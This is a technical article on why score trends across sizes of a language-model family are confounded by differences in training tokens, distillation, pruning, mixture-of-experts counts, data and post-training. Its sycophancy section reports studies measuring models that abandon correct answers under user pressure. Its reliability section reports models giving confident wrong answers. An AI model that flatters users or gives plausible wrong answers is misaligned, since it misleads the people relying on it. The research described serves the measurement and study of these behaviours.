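LLaMA 1 contains two cleaner pairs, 7B with 13B and 33B with 65B. Within each pair, the models share a token count, a learning rate and a batch size (the number of tokens processed between updates). On ARC Challenge the four models scored 47.6, 52.7, 57.8 and 56.0, in order of size. Token count and learning rate can't explain the small drop from 33B to 65B, because both models have the same values. The drop may well be noise or an effect of the prompt. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 65B model also scored slightly lower than the 33B model without a worked example in the prompt (23.8 against 24.9), but higher with one (31.0 against 28.3).

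The step from 13B to 33B is the confounded one. Using a 33B checkpoint taken at 1.0 trillion tokens would equalise the number of training tokens but not the learning-rate schedules.

Among the recent families, Qwen3's dense base models come closest to a fixed-token series. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team put every size through the same three stages of pretraining, about 36 trillion tokens in all. But the team chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each model, and the three smallest models use one embedding table for both input and output, while the larger ones use two. The fixed token count also gives the 0.6B model more than 50 times as many tokens per parameter as the 32B model. The series is therefore useful for comparing sizes at a fixed token count, but of little use for comparing them at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

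### Distilled and pruned small models

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the one token that actually came next. In distillation, it is the teacher's whole set of probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the quantity that the student's training minimises:

$$-\sum_x P_T(x \mid x_c)\,\log P_S(x \mid x_c)$$

Here x is a possible next token, x_c is the text so far, and P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to x. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. An ordinary target would contain only "Canberra", but the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities that "Sydney" is a common mistake, so it gets more information from the same number of tokens.

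Distillation can improve a small model's scores substantially. The Gemma 2 report compares two 2B models, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The one with ordinary pretraining averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the one distilled from a 7B teacher averaged 67.7. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* reports a similar result for models of roughly 1B parameters. A model with ordinary pretraining on 500 billion tokens averaged 43.0 on six benchmarks, while a distilled model averaged 44.4 after training on 220 billion.

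Google distilled Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models but trained the 27B model from scratch, so only the two smaller models' scores benefit from distillation. The released base models average 50.0, 70.2 and 74.4 on eight benchmarks, which makes the gains from size appear to level off after 9B. Subtracting a measured distillation gain of 7.4 points from the two smaller models' scores gives 42.6, 62.8 and 74.4. The last step grows from 4.2 points to 11.6, and most of the apparent flattening disappears (the last step is also a proportionally smaller increase in size than the first). This correction is crude because the 7.4-point gain was measured on a smaller model, in a shorter run and on other benchmarks, and because the 27B model was also trained on more tokens than the 9B. Still, the effect of the different training methods could be larger than the whole observed step. On a benchmark where going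 from 9B to 27B adds less than distillation does, the released 27B model would score below the 9B.

Distillation also complicates research on behaviour, because a student learns to match its teacher's probabilities, including any bias or misconception they contain. If only large models pick up some fault from ordinary text, distillation might pass it to small ones, and the fault would then look independent of size.

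Gemma 3 models of every size were distilled, but they may not have benefited equally. The Gemma Team compared a small and a large teacher and found that the small one was better for short training runs and the large one for long runs. Gemma 3's training runs range from 2 to 14 trillion tokens, and the team does not name the pretraining teacher in its technical report. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a student trained with a 3.8B teacher had better benchmark results than one trained with an 8B teacher, even after 300 billion tokens. Estimating the gain from distillation at one size and subtracting it from all the others would therefore be a mistake.

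Pruning goes further than distillation because the small model begins as part of a large one. The developer removes whole layers (depth pruning) or makes the layers narrower (width pruning), then retrains what is left, usually with the large model as teacher. The retraining token count therefore leaves out the training the weights received in the large model. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* describes an 8.3B pruned model, Minitron, that scored 63.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU after 94 billion tokens of retraining, while Llama 3 8B scored 65.3 after more than 15 trillion tokens. Minitron's retraining used only 11 tokens per parameter, which would suggest a badly undertrained model if it had been trained from scratch.

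Pruning can also lower the scores of the smaller models in a family. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a Llama 3.1 model that had half its layers removed and was then distilled on about 94 billion tokens. After some further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is about half the original model's score, and on a programming test it kept about a third. The paper calls this suggestive evidence only, because the model differs from its controlled experiments in several ways. A plot of score against size that included this model would show a steep gain in mathematics, but some of that gain would reflect damage from removing layers from the smaller model.

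In two families from 2026, the developers made the small sizes by pruning. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral prunes and distils Mistral Small 3.1, then prunes the result again for the next smaller size. The whole process makes a single pass through the data mix, so each size trains on a different stretch of data. The smallest model inherits weights from the longest chain of training, so there is no obvious token count to list for it. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes two rounds of pruning and distillation for the Mini model of a Korean-English family, with an intermediate teacher about half the size of the original.

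### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active, but a plot against model size can use only one. In the Llama 4 family, Maverick has 3.7 times as many total parameters as Scout, but both have 17 billion active parameters. Scout used more training compute, about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations to Maverick's 2.2 × 10²⁴ (using active parameters in the 6ND formula), because it was trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

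In the Qwen Team's tests of the base models, Maverick scored 85.2 on MMLU and Scout scored 78.3. On the competition problems in MATH, they scored 63.3 and 51.7. Maverick has more total parameters, so the results show standard scaling by that measure. Both models have the same number of active parameters, so differences in active parameters can't explain the gap. Scout used more training compute, so the results show inverse scaling by that measure, which McKenzie and colleagues prefer. If Scout's additional training tokens helped it, the gap understates the benefit of Maverick's extra parameters.

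The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores after post-training for all five Gemma 4 models, four of them dense and one a mixture-of-experts model. AIME is a mathematics competition, and Terminal Bench Hard is a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Total parameters | Active or effective parameters | AIME 2026 | Terminal Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5B | 2.3B | 37.5 | 3 |
| E4B | 8B | 4.5B | 42.5 | 8 |
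| 12B | 12B | 12B | 77.5 | 18 |
| 26B-A4B | 26B | 3.8B | 88.3 | 14 |
| 31B | 31B | 31B | 89.2 | 36 |

When the models are ordered by total parameters, AIME scores rise at every step, but Terminal Bench scores fall from 18 to 14 before rising to 36. Ordering them by active parameters moves the 26B model to second place. The AIME scores are then 37.5, 88.3, 42.5, 77.5 and 89.2, and the Terminal Bench scores are 3, 14, 8, 18 and 36, so both drop from the second model to the third. A mixture-of-experts model may store knowledge like a large model but compute each token like a small one, which would help more on some tests than on others, but these scores can't confirm that.

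Google gives the two smallest models' sizes as 2.3B and 4.5B "effective" parameters because it leaves out per-layer embeddings, which are extra lookup tables that supply information to each layer. The models have 5B and 8B parameters when these embeddings and the encoders are included.

The Qwen Team found that its mixture-of-experts base models matched dense ones trained on the same data while using a fifth of the active parameters. On that estimate, Qwen3-30B-A3B performs like a dense model of about 15B, so it looks very good for its size when plotted by active parameters (3B) and poor when plotted by total parameters (30B). *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* describes the Qwen3.5 models. The largest one listed is the 397B model by total parameters but the 27B model by active parameters, since the 397B model uses only 17 billion per token. It is safest to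 give dense and mixture-of-experts models separate curves.

### Data changes between runs and during them

The Gemma Team included audio in the pretraining data for Gemma 4's E2B, E4B and 12B models, but not for the 26B and 31B. The 12B model also handles sound and images without the separate encoders that the other Gemma 4 models use. If audio training made a model slightly better at informal speech and worse at everything else, the scores of all three smaller models would shift, and a plot of score against size would have a step between 12B and 26B. A researcher who tested only text would have no reason to suspect that audio caused the step.

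A later data cutoff has a similar effect. If a developer trains the largest model last, on web text from an extra year, that model can answer questions about events after the smaller models' cutoff. Its score rises sharply on those questions and hardly changes on the rest. Newer web text may also contain the benchmark. Ul Islam and Zaman found no release that fully met their criterion for reporting overlap between training and test data, though some developers had published partial checks.

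Models trained on the same proportions of each source can still differ in how often they repeat it. All four LLaMA 1 models drew 4.5% of their tokens from Wikipedia, but the two larger models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and made 2.45 passes through it, while the two smaller ones trained on 1.0 trillion and made about 1.75. In a test of how much Wikipedia a model can recite, the larger models would have the advantage of more repetition as well as more parameters. For Llama 4, Meta describes an overall mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. Maverick trained on 22 trillion, which is less than one pass through that mixture, and Scout trained on 40 trillion, which may be more than one.

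DeepSeek's latest release gives an idea of how much the recipe can matter relative to size. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base model of V4-Flash scored 68.3 and that of V4-Pro scored 73.5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists almost four times as many active parameters for Pro as for Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 74.1 for the new Flash model, which is still much smaller than Pro. DeepSeek credits substantial improvements to its data, but it also changed the architecture. Someone who compared V4.1-Flash with V4-Pro would conclude that size had no effect on this test, while a comparison using the original V4-Flash would show a gain of 5.2 points.

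Developers also change the data during a run. Qwen3's first stage is about 30 trillion tokens of general text. The second is about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code and synthetic text (text that other models generated), and the learning rate falls faster. The third consists of long documents. Every size goes through all three stages, so the schedule does not confound a comparison of the finished models, but it does affect a curve drawn through one model's checkpoints. A jump in mathematics scores after 30 trillion tokens would look like an ability that appears at a certain amount of compute, even though the data changed at the same point.

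### Why developers train the sizes differently

Much of this variation follows from the cost of using a model. Chinchilla's rule minimises only the cost of training, but Touvron and colleagues pointed out that a developer also pays for every response the model generates. With many users, a small model trained for longer can be cheaper overall than a large one of equal quality. The rule would give a 10B model about 200 billion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that their 7B model was still improving after 1 trillion. Google designs Gemma for phones, laptops and single graphics cards, where memory limits the number of parameters, so it has to improve quality through longer training or distillation instead.

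The usual reason to distill or prune is to save training compute. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) calls training a whole family from scratch prohibitively expensive and uses an existing large model to produce smaller ones with far fewer tokens. With Gemma 2, the Gemma Team instead hoped to get more from each token, noting that small models had needed up to 15 trillion tokens for the latest improvements of 1 or 2%.

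Compute doesn't explain every difference in pretraining between sizes. Training Gemma 3's 1B model on the same 14 trillion tokens as the 27B model would have taken only about 4% of the larger model's compute by the 6ND formula, though the formula leaves out the compute needed to run a teacher. Google may have judged the gain too small to be worthwhile.

Developers also rarely train every model in a family at the same time. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash about three months after its report on V4, and the smaller model benefited from whatever the company had learned in between. When a family grows this way, its smallest model may have the newest recipe.

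### What closed developers disclose

Closed developers sell their models in tiers, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and researchers sometimes treat the tiers as sizes. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter counts, architectures or full training data of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1. Anthropic also withholds parameter counts. The leaderboard Google published with Gemma 4 lists total and active parameter counts for the open models but has dashes for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

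Outsiders cannot calculate tokens per parameter for these tiers or find out whether the smaller model was distilled from the larger. The word "mini" could mean fewer active parameters, fewer total parameters or just a lower price. Comparing the tiers therefore can't support a claim about the effect of size.

Different model names can refer to the same model, even when its weights are public. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* found that "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", two names in DeepSeek's paid interface, both led to V4-Flash, running in different modes. It would therefore have been a mistake to plot them as two models of different sizes.

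## How instruction tuning and RLHF differ between sizes

Two models pretrained identically can still behave differently if their developer post-trains them differently. Post-training can vary in its amount, data, method or reward model (the model of human preferences that supplies the scores in RLHF). The amount varies in BLOOM, a family of open models from the BigScience research collaboration. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) lists token counts for BLOOM's six sizes before and after instruction tuning. The differences between these counts are about 3.7, 0.5, 8.4, 8.4, 4.2 and 2 billion tokens, from the 560-million-parameter model up to the 176-billion one. The amount of tuning follows no obvious pattern with size, and the 1.7B model had about 17 times as much as the 1.1B model.

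### Qwen3's two methods

Qwen3 is the clearest documented case of a difference in method. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen Team post-trained its flagship models in four stages. It first fine-tuned them on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Next, it fine-tuned them to answer either with written-out reasoning ("thinking" mode) or without it. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, partly with a reward model trained on human preferences.

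The team replaced these stages with a two-step process for the five dense models from 0.6B to 14B and the 30B mixture-of-experts model. It first trained each model on responses from larger Qwen3 models. It then had the model write its own responses and adjusted the model's probabilities to match those of a teacher, either the 32B or the 235B model. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full stages. In a plot of the dense models by size, the post-training method therefore changes between 14B and 32B.

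The team compared reinforcement learning with further distillation on the 8B model, using only mathematics and coding problems. Both runs started from the same partly distilled checkpoint, which scored 55.0 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6, and further distillation raised it to 74.4. The released 32B model scores 81.4, which is 7.0 points above the distilled 8B model and 13.8 above the one trained with reinforcement learning. The choice of method for the smaller model therefore changes the apparent benefit of size by about a factor of two.

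The team's scores for the released models also contain some reversals. AutoLogi consists of logic puzzles, and MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Post-training | AIME 2024, thinking | AutoLogi, thinking | AutoLogi, non-thinking | MATH-500, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Distillation | 10.7 | 61.6 | 37.4 | 55.2 |
| 1.7B | Distillation | 48.3 | 83.2 | 59.8 | 73.0 |
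| 4B | Distillation | 73.8 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 84.8 |
| 8B | Distillation | 76.0 | 89.1 | 76.5 | 87.4 |
| 14B | Distillation | 79.3 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| 32B | Four stages | 81.4 | 87.3 | 78.5 | 88.6 |

AIME scores rise throughout, but the other three columns rise up to 14B and then fall, a pattern called inverted-U scaling. The fall coincides with the change of method, which is a plausible cause. The 14B model may have learned something from the 235B model that the 32B model's own training did not provide, but the report does not specify which teacher each student had. The scores also can't establish that the change of method caused the drop. The 32B model beats the 14B model on many other tests, and on ZebraLogic, another set of puzzles, the distilled 4B model scores 35.2 without thinking while the distilled 8B model scores only 26.7.

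The amount of reinforcement learning matters too. The 235B model's AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps, so stopping early at one size could easily distort the trend across sizes. Later training stages can also raise scores on one test while lowering them on another. Between the second stage and the fourth, the 32B model's thinking-mode score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME but rose from 63.3 to 85.5 on the team's own test of tool use.

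Alibaba kept distillation in at least one later family. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training for models that handle both images and text, using fine-tuning, then distillation from a stronger teacher, then reinforcement learning. The distillation used only text but also improved reasoning about images.

### RLHF on seven sizes at Anthropic

The same post-training may help large models and harm small ones. The best-known early evidence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which used seven Anthropic language models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. For RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with the models and made about 96,000 comparisons of responses for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

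"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after RLHF. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for the small models and raised it for the 13B and 52B models. With worked examples, the average for the two largest models stayed about the same. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, RLHF raised the large models' scores, and the gain grew with size.

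The effect of RLHF depends on model size, so capability rises more steeply with size after RLHF than before. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions if people extrapolate from it naively. Someone who had tested only the smaller models in 2022 would have concluded that RLHF reduces capability.

The procedure suited the largest size best, so it is less clear that parameter count caused the difference. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models. The small models' responses were unlike anything in that data, so the reward models may have scored them inaccurately. Bai and colleagues also found small models harder to keep stable during reinforcement learning, and cut some runs short in their robustness tests. The small models might have lost less if the preference data had come from small models.

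Those robustness tests also show why the choice of reward model matters. In one set, every language model trained against a 52B reward model, while in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Language models trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52B reward model. A developer who matches the reward model to the size of each language model therefore gives the small ones a worse training signal, even if the code and the human data are identical.

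### Sycophancy with and without post-training

Much of the research on size and behaviour concerns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In an influential early study from 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF increased sycophancy in models of up to 52 billion parameters, as reported in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). That paper applies three of their tests to Google's PaLM models and to Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. In PaLM, sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. It also rose with size in Flan-PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it in every model.

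Instruction tuning can't be the only cause of the rise with size, since the rise also appears in the base models. Pretraining differences between the sizes could still explain it, because each Flan-PaLM model was fine-tuned from the PaLM model of the same size.

Later studies disagree about the direction of the trend. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which larger models were more sycophantic and another, of 17 models, in which they were more resistant. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score images and found a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size, though the reported p-value implies that only six models were tested. *SyPS* (2026) found that a 70B model was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models between 7B and 14B varied widely, which it attributes partly to family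 and training. Such disagreement is to be expected if post-training affects sycophancy and each study tests a different mix of post-trained models.

The most useful study here, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and De Marez and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added pressure towards the wrong answer, such as an expert's opinion, the user's own belief or a bribe, and counted how often the model changed its answer.

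They treat a change of answer as crossing a threshold. The model's margin for the truth is

$$S = \log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

If the margin is 2 under a neutral prompt and pressure lowers it by 3, it ends at −1 and the model gives the wrong answer. If the margin started at 12, the same model would still answer correctly after a drop of 5 or even 10. A model can therefore become more robust either by favouring the correct answer more strongly under a neutral prompt or by shifting less under pressure.

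In 17 of the 23 pairs, the instruction-tuned model was more robust under its most damaging kind of pressure. Of the six exceptions, five had 4 billion parameters or fewer and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. The rate of changed answers fell clearly with size in the instruction-tuned models but showed no significant trend in the base models. Someone could therefore conclude that size protects against this kind of sycophancy or that it has no effect, depending on whether they tested only the post-trained models or only the base models.

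Counting changed answers hides an improvement in the base models, so both conclusions are too simple. When De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest base models within each family, the larger one kept the higher margin under pressure in 81.0% of cases. Usually the improvement was too small to change the answer. In the instruction-tuned models, the margin grew 2.7 times as much with size as in the base models, so many more answers crossed the threshold.

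The paired comparison of margins uses only 87 distinct questions, and only Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 show a single clean crossover from harm to benefit as size increases. Matching each base model with its own tuned version controls for pretraining but doesn't make post-training the same at every size. "Instruction-tuned" here means the result of the developer's full procedure, which for Qwen3 is distillation at every size up to 14B. Some of the apparent interaction with size could therefore come from differences in recipe.

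### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Zhou and colleagues asked whether larger and more heavily post-trained models are more reliable from a user's point of view. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023:

- Ten from OpenAI: four sizes of GPT-3 without post-training, three later versions of the largest GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4.
- Ten from Meta: four LLaMA 1 base models, three Llama 2 base models and the three chat versions of those.
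- Twelve from BigScience: six BLOOM base models and their instruction-tuned versions, called BLOOMz.

The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data, and the models received each question in 15 wordings. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses include refusals, hedges and text that isn't an answer. They also surveyed people about how hard the questions were.

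Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Suppose, for example, that a base model gives 20 correct, 50 avoidant and 30 incorrect responses to 100 questions, and the post-trained version gives 50, 5 and 45. The post-trained model is much more accurate, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 90% of the time (45 out of 50), compared with 37.5% for the base model (30 out of 80).

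The models also did not become reliable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest ones. The models did not consistently avoid answering more often as questions got harder. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the outputs often accepted wrong answers as correct, and their checking was dependable only for easy additions and a fair range of anagrams.

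In the OpenAI models, size and post-training are almost completely confounded. The four base models range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and all six later models are post-trained. Three of those six have 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not officially disclosed the sizes of the others. No small OpenAI model in the set has post-training, so we cannot tell from these models what effect post-training would have had at a smaller size.

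Zhou and colleagues knew this, so they ran a separate analysis on LLaMA and BLOOM, which supply nine pairs of models with the same pretraining, one with post-training and one without. The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more incorrect answers. This is good evidence that post-training affects both. The one weakness is that they compressed the largest BLOOMz model to run it and ran its base version through an outside service, so those two may also differ in numerical precision.

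The evidence about size is weaker. For base models, the share of incorrect answers rose considerably with training compute, but the plot pools GPT-3, BLOOM and LLaMA. All eight base models trained with less than 4 × 10²² operations are GPT-3 or BLOOM, and seven of the nine trained with more are LLaMA. Part of the slope could therefore come from differences between families. BLOOM's base models allow a better comparison of sizes, since five were trained on 350 billion tokens and the largest on 366 billion. Zhou and colleagues report that their observations about the other two families also hold for BLOOM.

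"Less reliable" also depends on how much credit a model deserves for not answering. The base models' avoidance was mostly rambling or irrelevant text, so post-training did not remove any existing caution. The change still matters to users, because a plausible wrong answer is harder to spot than nonsense. Zhou and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and those models are now old too.

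### How longer pretraining can weaken a fine-tuned model

In the examples so far, the bend came from post-training or from how it suits each model size. Pretraining can also cause a bend that appears only after post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints from the pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and gave each one the same instruction tuning. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs.

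The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion training tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. It performed no better than a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

The checkpoints came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as token count. To remove that confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then either fine-tuned each finished model or added random noise to its parameters.

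The same disturbance did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Early in pretraining, the gains from extra tokens outweighed the added fragility, but with a large enough disturbance, the disturbed model eventually got worse with every further token. Springer and colleagues call the curve U-shaped because they plot prediction error, so performance follows an inverted U. Gentler fine-tuning delays the point where performance starts to fall but also limits how much the model can learn.

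The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the harm starts. OLMo-1B's decline began at 2.5 trillion tokens, but this is not a general limit, because the turning point varied with the size of the disturbance and the fine-tuning task.

If fragility grows with tokens per parameter, unequal token counts can produce a reversal even when every model in the family had the same instruction tuning. In this invented example, the 4B model was trained on six times as many tokens per parameter as the others.

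| | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 500 | 3,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Base model's accuracy | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| Points lost in instruction tuning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy after instruction tuning | 49 | 48 | 53 | 55 |

The base models improve with each increase in size, but the tuned ones dip at 4B and then recover. The token count causes this dip, though a reader would probably attribute it to the instruction tuning or to something odd about 4 billion parameters.

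In most released families, the smallest model has the most training tokens per parameter. Any extra fragility from this would lower the smallest model's score, making the curve steeper instead of bending it. A bend would require an unusually high ratio at a middle or large size. The effect Springer and colleagues measured is also only 2 or 3%, so fragility is a plausible explanation for a small dip in a tuned family but a poor one for a large swing.

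### Comparing base with base and post-trained with post-trained

Anyone who finds a reversal in a released family should plot the base and post-trained models as separate curves, using the same questions, and check whether both curves turn at the same size.

| Base models | Post-trained models | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Reversal | Size, or a difference in pretraining |
| No reversal | Reversal | Different post-training, or the same post-training acting differently by size or token count |
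| Reversal | No reversal | Post-training that corrects or hides the reversal |

A single curve should never mix the two kinds of model. A curve through the OpenAI models in Zhou and colleagues' study, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, would mix them.

The test can only rule out explanations. If a reversal appears on both the base and post-trained curves, post-training isn't needed to explain it, but a pretraining confound still could, because each post-trained model inherits its base model's token count and data. If a reversal appears only after post-training, that doesn't prove that the developer changed its methods between sizes, as the OLMo-1B result illustrates.

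The scoring method alone can create a difference between the curves. Base models often fail to produce anything that looks like an answer, and small ones may fail more often than large ones. Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, as De Marez and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. A graded measure such as their margin is also safer than a count of right and wrong answers, which can stay flat while the model improves.

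Sometimes a report gives scores for only the base models or only the post-trained ones. The Qwen Team did not report AutoLogi scores for its base models, so we can't tell from its report whether the drop at 32B was there before post-training. A base model may also have been trained on instruction data. Qwen3's pretraining data includes synthetic questions with answers and synthetic instructions, so its base models have already had some of what instruction tuning usually provides.

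When the trend across sizes reverses only in the post-trained models, a researcher with access to the base models can instruction-tune them all on the same data, as Springer and colleagues did with their checkpoints. If the reversal disappears, the developer's post-training is the likely cause. If it remains, the same tuning is affecting the models differently because of their size or their pretraining. The researcher needs to tune the learning rate separately at each size, because a rate that suits one model may erase much of what another learned in pretraining.

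## What Pythia and OLMo hold fixed

The surest way to keep recipe differences out of a size comparison is to train models specifically for it. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models openly, did this with Pythia in 2023, aiming to keep as much as possible the same at every size. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since released three generations of its OLMo family, along with the training data and code. Ai2 built OLMo to be a strong family that outsiders could study, and researchers compare sizes within it too. OLMo's recipes differ between sizes, but Ai2 publishes the differences.

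### How EleutherAI trained Pythia

Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained each size twice, once on the Pile, an English collection of web text, books, code and papers, and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. Each of the 16 models was trained on just under 300 billion tokens, in batches of 2,097,152 tokens. The eight models trained on each version of the Pile received the batches in the same order, so after any given number of updates they had all processed the same text.

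The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model, starting before training, then after updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every 1,000 updates. The team also published a tool for recovering the text in each batch. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the first set of models made slightly less than one pass through it. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion, so the second set made about one and a half passes. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the repetition hurt benchmark scores.

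The fixed order allows experiments that most released families do not. The team took checkpoints of four model sizes, each with 7% of training left, and resumed training on the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Each altered model could then be compared with an original whose training data differed only in those pronouns. One test measured how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a less stereotyped version. The swap reduced this bias at all four sizes, most clearly in the larger models, which were also more biased before the change. Because the data changed in the same way at every size, the different results come from an interaction between data and size rather than confounding. However, the bias scores were noisy during training, and the team could not tell whether the models or the test caused the noise.

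### The first version and its correction

The preliminary Pythia models that EleutherAI released during the project differed across sizes in batch size and final learning rate. The models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches of 4 million tokens, while the rest used 2 million. The learning rate fell to 10% of its starting value in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, but to zero in the two largest.

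Either difference could have changed the shape of a curve plotted against model size. The 1B model had a smaller batch than its neighbours on both sides, so an effect of batch size would have produced a kink at 1B. An effect of the final learning rate would have produced a step between 2.8B and 6.9B. A later experiment with OLMo 2 suggests how big such a step can be. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B checkpoint on another 50 billion tokens of its pretraining mix while lowering the learning rate to zero. Its average on a set of multiple-choice tasks rose from 69.6 to 74.0. The extra text can hardly explain this, since it added little more than 1% to the 4 trillion tokens the model had already been trained on.

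Biderman and colleagues retrained both sets of models with one batch size and one rule for the final learning rate. They expected their findings to change little, and they confirmed this by rerunning every analysis. Training the eight sizes once took about 136,000 GPU-hours, so retraining both sets took about 272,000. The original differences in batch size and learning rate had little effect on their analyses, but they might have affected another behaviour more.

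The new models replaced the old ones on 31 March 2023, and EleutherAI kept the old ones available under a separate label. It had already renamed the models that January to include embeddings in their parameter counts, so "800M" became 1.0B and "13B" became 12B. A paper from early 2023 may therefore use different names, different weights or both. The current files also need checking. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) mentions two defects in the 2.8B model's repository, and its procedure checks that no two checkpoints in a repository are the same file.

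### What still changes with size in Pythia

Pythia models of different sizes share the same training text, but several other things change with size. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) calls Pythia "uniquely suited for studying the effect of model scale in isolation", which is fair with respect to the training text only. The ratios below use 300 billion tokens and the nominal model sizes.

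| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 10.0 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 6.0 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 730 |
| 1.0B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 1.2B | 24 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 2.5B | 32 | 2,560 | 1.6 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 6.4B | 32 | 4,096 | 1.2 | 43 |
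| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 5,120 | 1.2 | 25 |

The peak learning rate falls by a factor of eight from the smallest model to the largest. The network's shape also changes, but unevenly. From 410M to 1B, the width doubles while the number of layers drops from 24 to 16. If a behaviour depended mainly on depth, the 1B model could do worse than the 410M one, and the curve would bend for a reason largely unrelated to total size.

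The same unevenness makes a few pairs of models useful for comparison. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 32 attention heads, so most of the added parameters come from width. The 1.0B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth, and the 1.4B model has twice as many attention heads. The learning rate also differs within each pair.

Whether the parameter count includes embeddings matters a great deal for small models. Embeddings make up almost three-quarters of the 70M model's parameters, so Pythia covers a 170-fold range in total parameters but a 600-fold range without embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding embeddings for most analyses.

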